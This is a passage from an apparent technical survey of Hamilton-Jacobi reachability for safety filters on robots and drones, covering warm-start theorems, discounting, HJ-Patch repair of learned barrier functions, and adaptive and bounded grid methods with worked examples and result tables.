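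They tested the bounds on a model of a genetic circuit with one slow and one fast state, using η = 0.1 and a horizon of 0.5. The bounds failed with ε = 1 but held with ε = 0.01, where the value function barely depended on the fast state. The experiment did not determine where between these values the bounds begin to hold.

A second model, of a growing cell population, had 20 fast states for molecules inside the cells and three slow ones, so the reduction cut it from 23 dimensions to three. The full model could not be solved directly. Hirsch and Herbert simulated two trajectories with ε = 0.01, using the control from the smaller model. One reached the goal and the other missed it, as the bounds predicted. The disturbance was random, so these simulations did not test the worst case.

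The ten-dimensional quadcopter is a less promising candidate. It would shrink to six states if pitch and roll settled instantly, but with the constants in the previous section, the slower part of the pitch response has a time constant of about 0.65 s. A drone moving at 3.5 m/s covers 2.3 m in that time, nearly half the width of the 5 m flight space. The tilt therefore responds too slowly to be dropped on the basis of speed alone.

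## Warm-starting from an earlier solution

Decomposition shrinks the grids, but a four-dimensional subsystem can still take an hour or more to solve, and each solution holds only for one set of conditions. A heavier payload, a stronger wind or a new obstacle makes it invalid. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot that discovers its surroundings through sensors would strictly need a new solution after every observation.

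A warm start begins the new computation from the old solution instead of from the failure function l. In 2019, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues proved that the final answer is never too optimistic, and they identified changes after which it is exact. In their tests, a warm start cut the number of steps by almost two thirds in one case but nearly doubled it in another.

### Two theorems about the starting function

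Let k be the starting function, usually the old V*. The solver takes the same backward steps as before and still replaces V with l wherever V exceeds l. Only the initial values differ, with V_k(x, 0) = k(x). After the solver has worked back to time t, the result is

V_k(x, t) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of min { lowest l along the trajectory from t to 0, k at the end of the trajectory }

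The starting function therefore acts as an estimate of what happens beyond the horizon. V_l denotes the standard value function, which starts from k = l.

The first theorem holds for every k:

V_k(x, t) ≤ V_l(x, t) for all x and all t < 0

The formula for V_k takes the minimum of the standard score and one extra number, which can lower the result but never raise it. This holds for every control and disturbance, so V_k is never above V_l after choosing the best control and the worst disturbance. As the horizon grows, V_l decreases to V*, so a converged warm start is never above V* and its unsafe set contains the true one.

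The proof assumes that V_k converges, but it may not for an arbitrary k. Suppose a point circles forever at constant speed, with no control and no failure states nearby. If k varies around the circle and is always below l, each step moves the values of k along the circle, and V_k never converges. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) makes convergence an explicit condition of its version of the theorem.

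The second theorem gives an exact answer:

if k(x) ≥ V*(x) for all x, then V_k converges to V*

The proof compares starting from k with starting from V*. Starting from V* changes nothing, because V* is already the converged solution. Raising the starting function from V* to k can never lower the result, so V_k stays at or above V*. By the first theorem, V_k also stays at or below V_l. Since V_l converges down to V*, V_k must converge to V* too.

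### The car with different brakes

For the braking car with a = 1 m/s², the old solution is V* = p − v²/2 when the car is moving toward the wall. If the brakes weaken to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance from 2 m/s grows from 2 to 2.5 m. The old solution is at or above the new one at every state, so the second theorem applies and warm-starting from the old solution gives the exact new one.

At v = −2, the old solution has a slope of 2 in velocity, so the Hamiltonian is 1 · (−2) + 2 · 0.8 = −0.4. V starts to fall at 0.4 m per second of backward time. After s seconds, the computed margins are

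2 + 0.4s − 0.08s² from the old solution

2s − 0.4s² from l

Both margins reach 2.5 m at s = 2.5, the time the car needs to stop. The warm start is closer to the answer until then, but it needs just as much backward time to become exact. It saves steps only because the solver stops once the changes are small. With the time step (0.01 s) and stopping tolerance (0.001) that Herbert and colleagues used, and a top speed of 2 m/s, the standard start would stop after about 238 steps and the warm start after about 188. The margin would then be 6 mm too short with the standard start and 31 mm too short with the warm start, so part of the warm start's saving comes from accepting a larger error on the unsafe side.

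If the brakes improve to 1.25 m/s² instead, the true margin shrinks to 1.6 m and the old solution lies below the new one. Only the first theorem applies, and it guarantees only that the computed margin is at least 1.6 m. Here the Hamiltonian is +0.5 at v = −2, so V rises and the computed margin reaches 1.6 m.

Whether V can rise also depends on the software. Weekly and Bayen's rule takes the minimum of the new and previous values, so V can never increase and the car would keep its old 2 m margin. The Stanford library applies a similar rule when it computes tubes. Reusing a solution after a favourable change requires a solver that limits V by l rather than by its previous value.

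### Which changes keep the answer exact

Herbert and colleagues apply the two theorems to changes in the failure set, the control range and the disturbance bound, starting each computation from the old solution.

| Change | New true solution | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger failure set | Same or lower | Exact |
| Smaller failure set | Same or higher | Conservative |
| Smaller control range | Same or lower | Exact |
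| Larger control range | Same or higher | Conservative |
| Larger disturbance bound | Same or lower | Exact |
| Smaller disturbance bound | Same or higher | Conservative |

Enlarging the failure set must lower the failure function l everywhere for the exactness proof to hold. (The inequality is reversed in the published proposition.) Signed distance meets this requirement, but an arbitrary failure function could increase at some states, and the exactness guarantee would then fail.

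"Larger" means the new range contains the old one. Extra mass reduces a drone's control range if its thrust can go to zero, because the lighter drone could already produce every acceleration the heavier one can. If the motors have a minimum thrust, the heavier drone may also sink faster than the lighter one. In that case, neither range contains the other, and the solution is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

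Warm-starting still gives an exact answer when several harmful changes occur at once, but not when a harmful change is combined with a favourable one. Learned wind bounds often change in both ways. The Gaussian-process method of Herbert, Choi and colleagues can widen the bound at one height and narrow it at another. The bound can also shift, as it did when their simulated drone met the wind from the fan. The old solution can then be too high at some states and too low at others. Using a bound wide enough to contain both the old and new bounds restores the exactness guarantee for that wider bound, so the result is conservative for the actual wind. For the drone, however, this would discard the useful finding that the wind pushes it away from the floor.

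### Stopping before convergence

A drone in flight may have to use the result before the computation finishes. Stopping early is unsafe when the old solution is too high. With the weakened brakes, the computed margin after 1 s of backward time is 2.32 m, so a car at 2.4 m appears safe even though it needs 2.5 m to stop. A standard start is worse, giving a margin of 1.6 m after the same 1 s. The first theorem holds at every t, so a warm start never gives a more optimistic result than a standard start over the same backward time.

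Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues note that even in an unfinished result, a positive V_k(x, t) means some control can keep the system out of the failure set for at least the time covered so far. The car at 2.4 m can avoid the wall for one second, but it may already be too late to avoid hitting it later.

When k is at or below the new V*, so is every intermediate result. Any state that an intermediate result marks as safe is therefore safe, and the engineer can stop at any step. A safety filter also needs the states marked safe to form a control-invariant set, because it takes its override from the slopes of the same function. From each state in such a set, some control keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance does. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues prove that once an iteration produces a control-invariant set, all later iterations do as well. After a favourable change, the old safe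 set already has this property, but the set given by an arbitrary function below V* may not, and that function's slopes could point the override in the wrong direction.

### Starting functions that get stuck

A poor starting function can make the converged answer useless. Suppose k equals the same constant c everywhere. The formula for V_k then reduces to

V_k(x, t) = min { V_l(x, t), c }

With c = 1, the solver finds the correct safe set but reports no clearance above 1. With c = −1, it marks the whole state space as unsafe, and V never rises because a flat function has zero slope, which makes the Hamiltonian zero. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes an extreme case in which l stays between −L and L, and the standard update leaves every constant below −L unchanged.

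Herbert and colleagues looked for such failures with a double integrator that had to stay out of a strip of positions from −2 to 2. Starting from a function that was too low and had the wrong slopes everywhere, the computation classified the whole space as unsafe. They also started from zero everywhere and described the result as a slightly enlarged unsafe set. That description is correct only if a value of exactly zero counts as safe, because V_k stays at zero wherever the true value is positive. The usual rule counts zero as unsafe, which would make every state unsafe.

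In another test, the unsafe set was made of randomly placed circles, and the computation converged to the correct answer. Other systems gave similar results. The paper concludes that stuck cases are hard to find. Its tests support this for single updates, but a robot that always starts from its latest solution could carry a stuck region from one update to the next. Occasionally recomputing from l would remove it.

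### Discounted reachability

Discounting makes the iteration forget its starting function. Akametalu and colleagues score a trajectory by

L + inf over t ≥ 0 of (l(x(t)) − L) · e^(−λt)

where λ > 0 is the discount rate and l again lies between −L and L. Subtracting L makes every term zero or negative, so that multiplying by the shrinking exponential moves later values up toward L and they matter less. Without the subtraction, a small positive clearance far in the future would shrink toward zero and look more dangerous the later it came.

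Each step of length Δt multiplies the difference between the results from any two starting functions by at most γ = e^(−λΔt). This makes the update a contraction, which has only one fixed point, so the method converges to the same answer from every starting function, including the constants where the standard method gets stuck. The contraction property also allows other solution methods, such as policy iteration, or reinforcement learning when the equations of motion are unknown.

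However, the guaranteed rate of convergence can be slow. Herbert and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which guarantees only that the influence of the starting function halves every 693 steps. Discounting can also make unsafe states appear safe, because it raises the score of late failures. For example, if the car is 1 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it will hit the wall. But with γ = 0.999, steps of 0.01 s and L = 10, its discounted score under full braking is about 0.5, so the state appears safe.

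Herbert and colleagues therefore raised γ to 1 once the discounted iteration converged. The discounted solution lies at or above V*, so their second theorem implies that this last stage reaches the exact solution. Fisac and others use a related discounted update for reinforcement learning in higher dimensions. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this version adds the discount directly to the update, without deriving it from a score for whole trajectories, and that it doesn't guarantee convergence to the exact solution when the value function is approximate.

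### The theorems on a grid

Both warm-start proofs concern the continuous equation. They carry over to a grid if the numerical update also preserves order, meaning that raising the input never lowers the output. The scheme of Akametalu and colleagues preserves order because it moves each grid point forward by one time step and averages V over the surrounding points with nonnegative weights. High-order slope formulas, such as the fifth-order one that Weekly and Bayen use, do not always preserve order, so their results may violate the theorems slightly.

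The theorems compare warm-started and standard computations on the same grid. Even with an order-preserving scheme, a warm start that converges exactly will therefore have any grid error that the standard start has.

### Measured savings and losses

Herbert and colleagues compared all three methods on the double integrator and on the ten-dimensional quadcopter, which they split into its three subsystems.

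| Change | Guarantee | Standard start | Warm start | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger failure set | Exact | 115 steps, 6.4 s | 109 steps, 6.0 s | 231 steps, 12.5 s |
| Smaller failure set | Conservative | 110 steps, 6.0 s | 169 steps, 9.3 s | 385 steps, 21.2 s |
| Less control | Exact | 124 steps, 6.5 s | 111 steps, 6.0 s | 374 steps, 20.3 s |
| More control | Conservative | 124 steps, 6.8 s | 111 steps, 6.1 s | 374 steps, 20.5 s |
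| Larger disturbance | Exact | 311 steps, 21.4 s | 112 steps, 7.7 s | 195 steps, 13.3 s |
| Smaller disturbance | Conservative | 110 steps, 6.0 s | 213 steps, 11.7 s | 346 steps, 19.0 s |
| Quadcopter, more mass and wind | Exact | 86 steps, 3.7 h | 65 steps, 2.8 h | Over 401 steps, over 18 h |
| Quadcopter, less mass and wind | Conservative | 50 steps, 0.68 h | 48 steps, 0.67 h | 82 steps, 1.12 h |

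Most of the savings are small. The large one came from raising the maximum disturbance to the vehicle's velocity from 0 to 4. When the disturbance was removed, the warm start took almost twice as many steps as the standard start.

The braking car shows why an old solution can be a poor starting point. If gusts of 0.5 m/s² stop, the car regains its full braking of 1 m/s², and the margin it needs at 2 m/s falls from 4 to 2 m. The old solution overestimates the new margin by 2 m, while l, which requires no margin, underestimates it by 2 m. The warm start is therefore as far from the new solution as the standard start, and it needs the same number of steps. If the gusts that stopped had been stronger, l would have been the closer starting point.

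Herbert and colleagues summarise the results as a speedup of 1.6 times over the standard method. That matches the average for the four changes with an exactness guarantee, but the average over all eight rows is about 1.2. The two control rows may contain a copying error, because their step counts are identical in all three columns even though the changes go in opposite directions. The paper also prints the reduced control setting as a change from 1 to 8, where the 8 is presumably meant to be 0.8.

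In the first quadcopter test, the mass rose by 5 per cent, as if from rain or a package, and the bound on horizontal wind rose by 50 per cent. The warm start saved almost an hour. The result should have been exact, but it differed from the reference solution by up to 0.189 (19 cm if the values are in metres) in the horizontal subsystems. Herbert and colleagues do not report the direction of the error, which matters because a computation that starts too high and stops early marks too few states as unsafe.

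In the second test, the mass fell by 4 per cent from its original value and the horizontal wind bound by 5 per cent. The saving almost vanished, although the warm start still gave a conservative answer at every step. In 2021, Herbert, Choi and colleagues measured a much larger saving, about ninefold, on one subsystem of a similar model after an update to the learned wind bound.

The comparison with discounting is less conclusive. Herbert and colleagues did not tune the discount factor and acknowledge that tuning matters. Their claimed 6.2-fold speedup appears to come from step counts in one quadcopter test, which they stopped before the discounted method had converged.

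### Repairing a learned value function

The starting function can also be a formula that an engineer wrote by hand or the output of a neural network. The usual candidate is a control barrier function, a function h that is positive on a proposed safe set. The matching filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's among those that make h fall no faster than γh, where γ is now a positive rate that the engineer chooses. The machine therefore slows its approach to the boundary gradually, whereas the least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the boundary.

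A learned barrier function is rarely correct everywhere. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) uses such a function as the starting function k of an ordinary warm start, a method called RefineCBF. By the first theorem, a converged result is conservative regardless of how k was learned. But RefineCBF updates every grid point, even if k is wrong at only a few of them.

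HJ-Patch, which Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, introduced, updates only states near the proposed boundary:

1. Make a list of the grid points where |h| is at most a small threshold ζ. Leave out any that a neural-network verifier has already certified.
2. At each listed point, compute the Hamiltonian H. Where it is negative, lower h by the time step times |H|; elsewhere, keep h.
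3. Make a new list from the points whose values fell and the neighbours whose slopes depend on them. Keep only those still near the boundary.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

A point's Hamiltonian depends only on nearby values. If it was not negative and none of those values has changed, it is still not negative, and the method can skip the point. When the list is empty, no boundary point has a negative Hamiltonian, so some control can keep the system inside the set. Local updates also never remove more states than the same rule would remove on the full grid. The final set is therefore the largest control-invariant part of the network's candidate set.

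HJ-Patch can therefore remove unsafe states but cannot add safe ones that the network missed. The proof also holds only if ζ is large enough. If h changes by more than 2ζ between neighbouring grid points, the boundary can pass between them without either being on the list, and the method could finish without checking that part of it.

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues first tested HJ-Patch on a two-dimensional cruise-control problem with a fine grid. They started from the signed distance to the obstacle, which ignores limits on braking, and 14 of 100 deliberately dangerous runs failed. None failed after HJ-Patch repaired the function, which took 1.97 per cent as many updates as the global method. A second starting function, the correct solution with errors added near its boundary, failed in 51 per cent of runs before the repair and in none afterwards.

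Next they trained neural barrier functions for two quadcopter models, one with four states and one with six, and used coarser grids. They tested each function with two controllers, a neural network and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The table gives the share of simulated flights that became unsafe.

| Model and controller | Neural function | After global refinement | After HJ-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
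| 4 states, neural controller | 66.1% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 states, LQR | 52.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| 6 states, neural controller | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 states, LQR | 57.3% | 16.2% | 0.7% |

HJ-Patch evaluated the Hamiltonian 13 times less often than the global method in four dimensions and 100 times less often in six. These ratios compare the number of updates rather than computing time, which also includes some time to maintain the list.

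The failures after refinement show that the grids were too coarse for the guarantee. In the six-state test with the neural controller, global refinement made the original function less safe. HJ-Patch marked 3.7 per cent of that grid as safe, and the global method marked 2.8 per cent. In theory, the locally repaired set should fit inside the global one if the network marked no failure state as safe. The good six-dimensional result is therefore useful evidence of how the filter behaves, but it does not verify the filter's safety. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues suggest adding an artificial disturbance, scaled to the grid spacing, to cover the error between grid points, although this makes the safe set smaller.

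### Updating the safe set while the robot moves

Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues use both methods during operation and extend RefineCBF to systems with disturbances. They also correct the 2022 paper's claim that each iteration makes an invalid barrier function less unsafe. An ordinary warm start can mark more unsafe states as safe before it converges. Suppose k wrongly marks a small region as safe when failure from there is unavoidable. States that lead into that region will also be marked safe until the computation covers a long enough time horizon to include the failure.

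Their remedy is to let values only fall until the safe set becomes control-invariant, then switch to the ordinary update, which lets the set expand again. In an unchanging environment, the set of states wrongly marked as safe never grows during this process. After a harmful change, such as a new obstacle, the solver returns to the first phase. This doesn't guarantee the robot's safety, because the change may already have made its current state unsafe.

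In one simulation, a wheeled robot with four states (two position coordinates, speed and heading) discovered obstacles with a short-range laser scanner. Solving from scratch after each discovery was too slow and led to collisions. Taking the minimum of separate functions for the obstacles, which creates the leaking corners described earlier, also led to collisions. RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary one. HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and avoided collisions in nine of ten runs; a communication delay may explain the failure.

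The updates ran one to three times a second, and each covered 0.1 s of backward time, so a computation from scratch gained at most 0.3 s of foresight per second of driving. This was too little for a robot approaching an obstacle. A warm start keeps the foresight from the earlier solution and has to correct only what the new obstacle affects.

The hardware tests used RefineCBF or its two-phase version:

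- A wheeled robot turned back and found another route after a falling block closed its path. The outcome was similar in five trials.
- A quadcopter avoided an obstacle hidden behind another in all ten trials, with each update converging in less than 2 s.
- A quadcopter crossed a narrow passage with a fan in nine of ten trials. The wind bounds for different fan speeds came from earlier measurements.

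The comparison controller collided in every reported trial, but it received no information about the new obstacle or the wind. The hardware results therefore show the value of updating the safe set but do not isolate the effect of the warm start. A desktop computer did the calculations, a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, and Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues simulated the obstacle and wind sensors.

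They worked with at most four dimensions during operation, and faster solvers now weaken the case for warm starts at that size. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem from scratch in 16 ms with 31 grid points per dimension, and in 0.22 s with 51. Computing a safe set for unlimited time could take longer than their fixed-horizon problem, and they did not test a warm start with the same solver. In five or six dimensions, solving from scratch is still slow enough for a good starting function to matter, but both RefineCBF and HJ-Patch have to store the whole grid. For the ten-dimensional quadcopter, a learned starting function would help only after decomposition.

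## Coarse-to-fine and adaptive grids

A warm start needs an earlier solution, but none exists when an engineer computes a machine's first safe set. Instead, a solver can quickly compute a solution on a coarse grid and use it as the starting function on a fine grid. Herbert and colleagues combined this step with decomposition and warm-starting in 2021 and called it "a simple adaptive grid". Other methods called adaptive gridding work quite differently, and only some come with a proof that covers the error of the grid itself.

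### Four ways to use fewer points

Coarse-to-fine solving uses a coarse uniform grid, then a fine one. The fine grid is as large as it would be without the coarse step, so the method saves time but not memory. Herbert and colleagues used this technique with grids that do not adapt to the shape of the solution, and left "more sophisticated adaptive gridding" to future work.

A narrow-band method updates only the points near the boundary of the unsafe set. This works because the boundary's movement depends on its position and orientation, not on how steeply V rises beside it. HJ-Patch, which Tonkens and colleagues use for local repairs during operation, is similar. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, a flat band six points thick contains 12 per cent of the points in any number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, that is still about 10¹⁶ points. The band also lacks the interior values that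 a drone needs when it retreats to a smaller level set.

Cell splitting starts with large cells and divides only those that need more detail. The cells can end up small near the boundary of the safe set and large elsewhere, which can save time and memory.

A sparse grid follows a fixed pattern that has fine spacing along one axis only where the spacing along the others is coarse. With 31 interior points along each axis, a full grid has 923,521 points in four dimensions and 8 × 10¹⁴ in ten. The standard sparse grid has 769 points in four dimensions and 13,441 in ten.

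These savings depend on V being smooth. Omitting grid points causes little error where V curves gently, but it can cause large errors along a crease that runs diagonally to the axes. Interpolation on a sparse grid can also give a value higher than all the surrounding grid values, which could make an unsafe state look safe. Golpashin, Clark and Conway (2026), in *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control*, warn that sparse grids may miss localized features and steep gradients unless the user also refines the grids adaptively.

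Most of the successful applications are to problems without an adversary. Kang and Wilcox (2015), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality*, controlled the attitude of a rigid body with six states. Their method solves the problem at each point separately, so the computations can run in parallel, and then interpolates between the points with polynomials. They prove an upper bound on the approximation error, but estimate its size numerically. *Adaptive sparse grids for time dependent Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations in stochastic control* (2014) proves convergence to the viscosity solution for problems with random noise. Random noise is easier to handle than a worst-case disturbance because it tends to smooth out creases in the solution.

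### From a coarse grid to a fine one

The procedure of Herbert and colleagues has four steps:

1. Put the previous value function on a coarse uniform grid. For the first safe set, use the failure function l.
2. Solve the variational inequality on this grid until the values converge, using the current disturbance bound and a cheap formula for the slopes.
3. Transfer the result to the fine grid, interpolating to fill in the new points.
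4. Solve again from these values, with a more accurate slope formula, until they converge.

In four dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the work by about 32, because there are 16 times as many points and twice as many time steps. A pass at double the spacing therefore takes about 1/32 as much work. A whole series of coarser grids, each with double the spacing of the last, would add about 1/31 of the work of the fine pass (1/32 + 1/1,024 + …).

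The saving therefore depends almost entirely on how many steps remain on the fine grid. Suppose the fine grid needs 100 steps when it starts from l, and the coarse pass takes about as much computation as three of those steps. If the fine grid needs only 10 steps after the coarse pass, the whole computation is 7.6 times faster. If it needs 50, the speedup is 1.9, and if it needs 97, there is no speedup.

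The braking car shows why the fine grid may need few steps. Suppose it can brake at 1 m/s², and the solver estimates the slope in velocity from the difference between each point and its neighbour at the next lower speed. At 2 m/s, the true stopping margin is 2 m and the computed margin is 2 + h metres, where h is the spacing of the velocity grid in metres per second. A spacing of 0.25 m/s gives 2.25 m, and a spacing of 0.125 m/s gives 2.125 m.

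Starting the fine grid from the coarse answer leaves an error of 0.125 m at this speed, compared with 2.125 m when starting from l. But from either start, the correction spreads from low speeds to high ones and takes 2 s of backward time to reach 2 m/s, which is 200 time steps of 0.01 s. As with the weakened brakes, the better start saves steps only because of the stopping tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001 m per step, the solver stops after about four steps from the coarse answer, compared with more than 200 from l.

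The solver still returns a margin of 2.25 m, almost unchanged from the coarse answer. A tolerance tight enough to reach 2.125 m would remove most of the saving in computation. A small change per step is therefore weak evidence that the solution has converged on the fine grid.

The warm-start theorems also apply when the starting function is a coarse solution. A coarse solution is usually too high at some states and too low at others, so the theorems guarantee only that a converged answer is conservative. If the coarse error is known to be at most e, adding e to every value puts the starting function at or above the true solution and restores the exactness guarantee.

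### Where grid errors come from

A grid stores V only at its points, so a safety filter has to interpolate between them. For a curve whose second derivative is at most M in magnitude, linear interpolation between points a distance h apart is off by at most Mh²/8. The car's value function is concave in speed, so the interpolated value is too low and the error is conservative. Where V is convex, as it is around a small obstacle, the interpolated value is too high and makes states look safer than they are.

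A coarse grid can miss a thin obstacle entirely. Suppose a panel 20 cm thick divides a room 5 m across, and the grid has ten points along that axis, 56 cm apart. If the panel is midway between two points, each is 18 cm from its surface. The failure function is then 0.18 at both points, and interpolation gives 18 cm of clearance in the middle of the panel. With 50 points, the spacing is 10 cm and at least one point falls inside the panel.

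If the coarse grid missed a panel, the fine grid restores it because the solver caps V at l. The solver must still find every state from which a collision with the panel is unavoidable, which can take as many steps as starting from l. A coarse grid can also close a narrow gap between two walls. The values in the gap then start too low and rise to the correct level only if some control can take the machine safely out of the gap to states where the coarse solution was high enough.

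Numerical dissipation is the smoothing that keeps the computation stable. In its simplest form, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme adds this term to each update of V along each axis:

Δt · α · (V_left − 2V_middle + V_right) / 2h

Here α is the highest speed along the axis. The smoothing term raises V in valleys and lowers it on ridges. A small obstacle creates a valley, so smoothing can shrink the unsafe set around it. The fifth-order formula that Weekly and Bayen use makes the smoothing very small where V is smooth, but at a crease the slopes on the two sides differ however fine the grid is.

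A crease can also sit almost exactly on the boundary of the tube. Consider a balancing robot whose tilt x, in scaled units, follows ẋ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. The robot has fallen when x reaches 3, so l = 3 − x. Up to x = 1 the motor can stop the tilt from growing, but beyond that it grows exponentially. For a horizon of T seconds,

V = 3 − x for x ≤ 1

V = 2 − (x − 1)eᵀ for x > 1

With T = 5, the slope changes from −1 to −148 at x = 1, and V crosses zero at x = 1.013. If two neighbouring grid points are at 0.95 and 1.05, interpolation puts the boundary at 0.98, even with perfect values at both points. The boundary is off by only about a third of a cell, but the interpolated V at x = 1 is −1.7 instead of 2, which is meaningless as a clearance.

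### Convergence is not a bound

Weekly and Bayen describe the classical grid methods as "provably convergent", meaning that the error goes to zero as the grid spacing does. Convergence does not give the size or direction of the error on a given grid. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) start from this distinction in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. They note that the sets computed by existing Hamilton-Jacobi solvers are not guaranteed to contain the true sets or fit inside them at any particular resolution.

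For monotone (order-preserving) schemes, which the warm-start proofs also need, a convergence theorem of Crandall and Lions bounds the error by a constant times the square root of the time step. An engineer would need a value for the constant to turn this bound into a safety margin. The bound also shrinks slowly, since halving it requires a time step and grid spacing four times smaller, which in four dimensions means 1,024 times the work. The theorem does not cover high-order schemes in general, although they are usually more accurate in practice.

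*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) computes the same reach-avoid set, the states from which a system can reach a goal without failing, on a two-dimensional grid and on a three-dimensional one. The distance between the two boundaries, measured at 50,000 sampled points, shrank as the grid grew from 50 to 300 points per side. At 300, the mean distance was 0.0006 and the largest 0.0017 in normalized units, both less than the grid spacing. This convergence is useful evidence, but both boundaries come from grids, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to the two.

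### Bounding the value of a whole cell

Tabbara and colleagues get a guarantee at every resolution by computing one lower and one upper bound per cell on the true values of all its states. Their system moves in discrete time, from x to f(x, u), and has no disturbance. The method needs a Lipschitz constant L_f for f, which limits how far apart two nearby states can move in one step under the same control, and a similar constant L_l for the failure function.

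Let η be half the longest side of a cell s, and let c be its centre. The construction is as follows:

1. Bound the failure function on the cell by l̲(s) = l(c) − L_l·η and l̄(s) = l(c) + L_l·η.
2. For each control a, simulate one step from the centre. Draw a box around the result that extends L_f·η in every direction. Every state in the cell must land inside this box.
3. List all the cells that the box touches. These are the possible successors of s under a. Everything outside the grid counts as one failure cell that the system can never leave.
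4. Starting from l̲ and l̄, repeat these two updates until nothing changes:

V̲(s) ← min { l̲(s), max over a, min over successors s′, of V̲(s′) }

V̄(s) ← min { l̄(s), max over a, max over successors s′, of V̄(s′) }

The lower bound is calculated as if the system always lands in the worst cell the box touches, and the upper bound as if it always lands in the best. For example, suppose l is at least 0.25 on a cell, braking can lead to cells with lower bounds of 0.20 and −0.05, and steering can lead to cells with lower bounds of 0.10 and 0.22. Braking guarantees only −0.05, but steering guarantees 0.10, so V̲ is 0.10 and the whole cell is safe.

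Every state in the cell is safe if V̲ is positive and unsafe if V̄ is at most 0. Otherwise the cell is undecided, and counting it as unsafe is conservative. In the panel example, a cell 56 cm wide and centred on one of the two grid points would have l̲ = 0.18 − 0.28 = −0.10, so the method could not certify it as safe.

In the goal-reaching version of the method, discounting makes the bounds valid after every iteration. It does not work for pure avoidance, because Tabbara and colleagues' discount multiplies later clearances by ever smaller factors, so every safe state gets a value of exactly 0 and no positive lower bound is possible. They therefore use no discount for avoidance and run the lower bound to convergence, which takes finitely many steps because the bound can only take values already present in l̲.

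They also prove how close the bounds are to the true value on a uniform grid, but only for the discounted problem of reaching a goal. The error is at most 2Lη/(1 − γ), where L is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the failure and goal functions and γ is the discount factor. The theorem requires γL_f < 1 and a system that cannot leave the grid. This error bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so an engineer cannot use it to determine in advance how fine a grid an avoidance problem needs. After the computation, however, the difference between V̄ and V̲ bounds the error in every cell.

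### Splitting the undecided cells

The adaptive version starts from a uniform grid. It cuts every undecided cell in half along its longest side, recalculates the successors and both bounds, and repeats until the remaining undecided cells are smaller than a chosen size. Decided cells stay whole, but each round still recomputes the bounds over the entire grid. Tabbara and colleagues leave local updates to future work.

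The experiments ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. The main example was a Dubins car moving at speed 1 that had to stay inside a 6 by 6 square and out of a disc of radius 1.3. Every 0.3 s it chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. On a uniform grid of 120³ (1.73 million) cells, the method certified 973,616 cells as safe and 464,032 as unsafe. The rest were undecided, so the true unsafe set fills between 27 and 44 per cent of the volume. In a check that simulated one random state from each safe cell for 1,000 steps, every run kept the clearance guaranteed by the lower bound.

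An adaptive run of the same avoidance problem began with 80³ cells and took 22.1 s for six rounds of splitting. Six splits halve a cell twice along each of its three axes, so the smallest cells were the same size as those in a uniform grid of 32.8 million cells.

Four other systems had to reach a target disc while avoiding an obstacle. All but the oscillator used steps of 0.3 s.

| System | State dimension | Computing time | Volume classified |
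|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 292 s | 97.7% |
| Aircraft evasion | 3 | 1,301 s | 88.0% |
| Planar double integrator | 4 | 1,910 s | 94.3% |
| Kinematic bicycle | 5 | 64 s for eight rounds | 11.5% |

The computation for the oscillator was slow for the system's size, probably because it used a time step of 0.01 s. A state moves so little in one step that the method needs very small cells to detect that the state has left its cell.

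The computation for the bicycle, a simple car model with speed and steering angle as states, ran out of memory in the ninth round. Eight cuts are too few to halve a five-dimensional cell twice along every axis. The lists of successors also grow quickly with dimension. For the Dubins car, L_f is 1.35, so a box can touch three cells along each axis, or 27 in total. With the same L_f in five dimensions, a box could touch 243 cells for each of the bicycle's nine controls.

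Even when only undecided cells are split, the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension. Undecided cells lie near the boundary of the safe set, a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. In n dimensions, halving their width multiplies their number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹ at best, compared with 2ⁿ when every cell is split. That is 8 instead of 16 in four dimensions, and 512 instead of 1,024 in ten.

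Tabbara and colleagues also compared their method with two existing tools on the goal-reaching version of the Dubins problem. Their method took under 3 s with 120³ cells. ROCS 2.0, which also gives a guaranteed answer, took 18 s at a similar resolution and 1,443 s at a finer one, and certified a smaller set both times. An established Hamilton-Jacobi toolbox took 8,046 s and gave no guarantee, but it solved a continuous-time problem over a 25 s horizon, so the comparison is uneven. The tests used the uniform version of the new method, so the speed comes from how it computes the bounds and is little evidence for the benefit of splitting.

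The certificates apply to the discrete-time model. They cover commands that stay fixed between steps, which removes one cause of the collisions in Borquez's tests of safety filters. But the method checks for failure only at the end of each step. The Dubins car travels 0.3 units per step, so it could cut up to about 0.02 units into the edge of the disc, or pass through a wall thinner than 0.3 units, without being detected. Tabbara and colleagues also compute f by numerical integration, and point out that a validated solver could bound the resulting error.

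The analysis also omits wind. Enlarging each box by the maximum distance the wind could push the system would keep the lower bound valid, since that bound already assumes the worst successor. However, it would leave more cells undecided.

### Placing points with reinforcement learning

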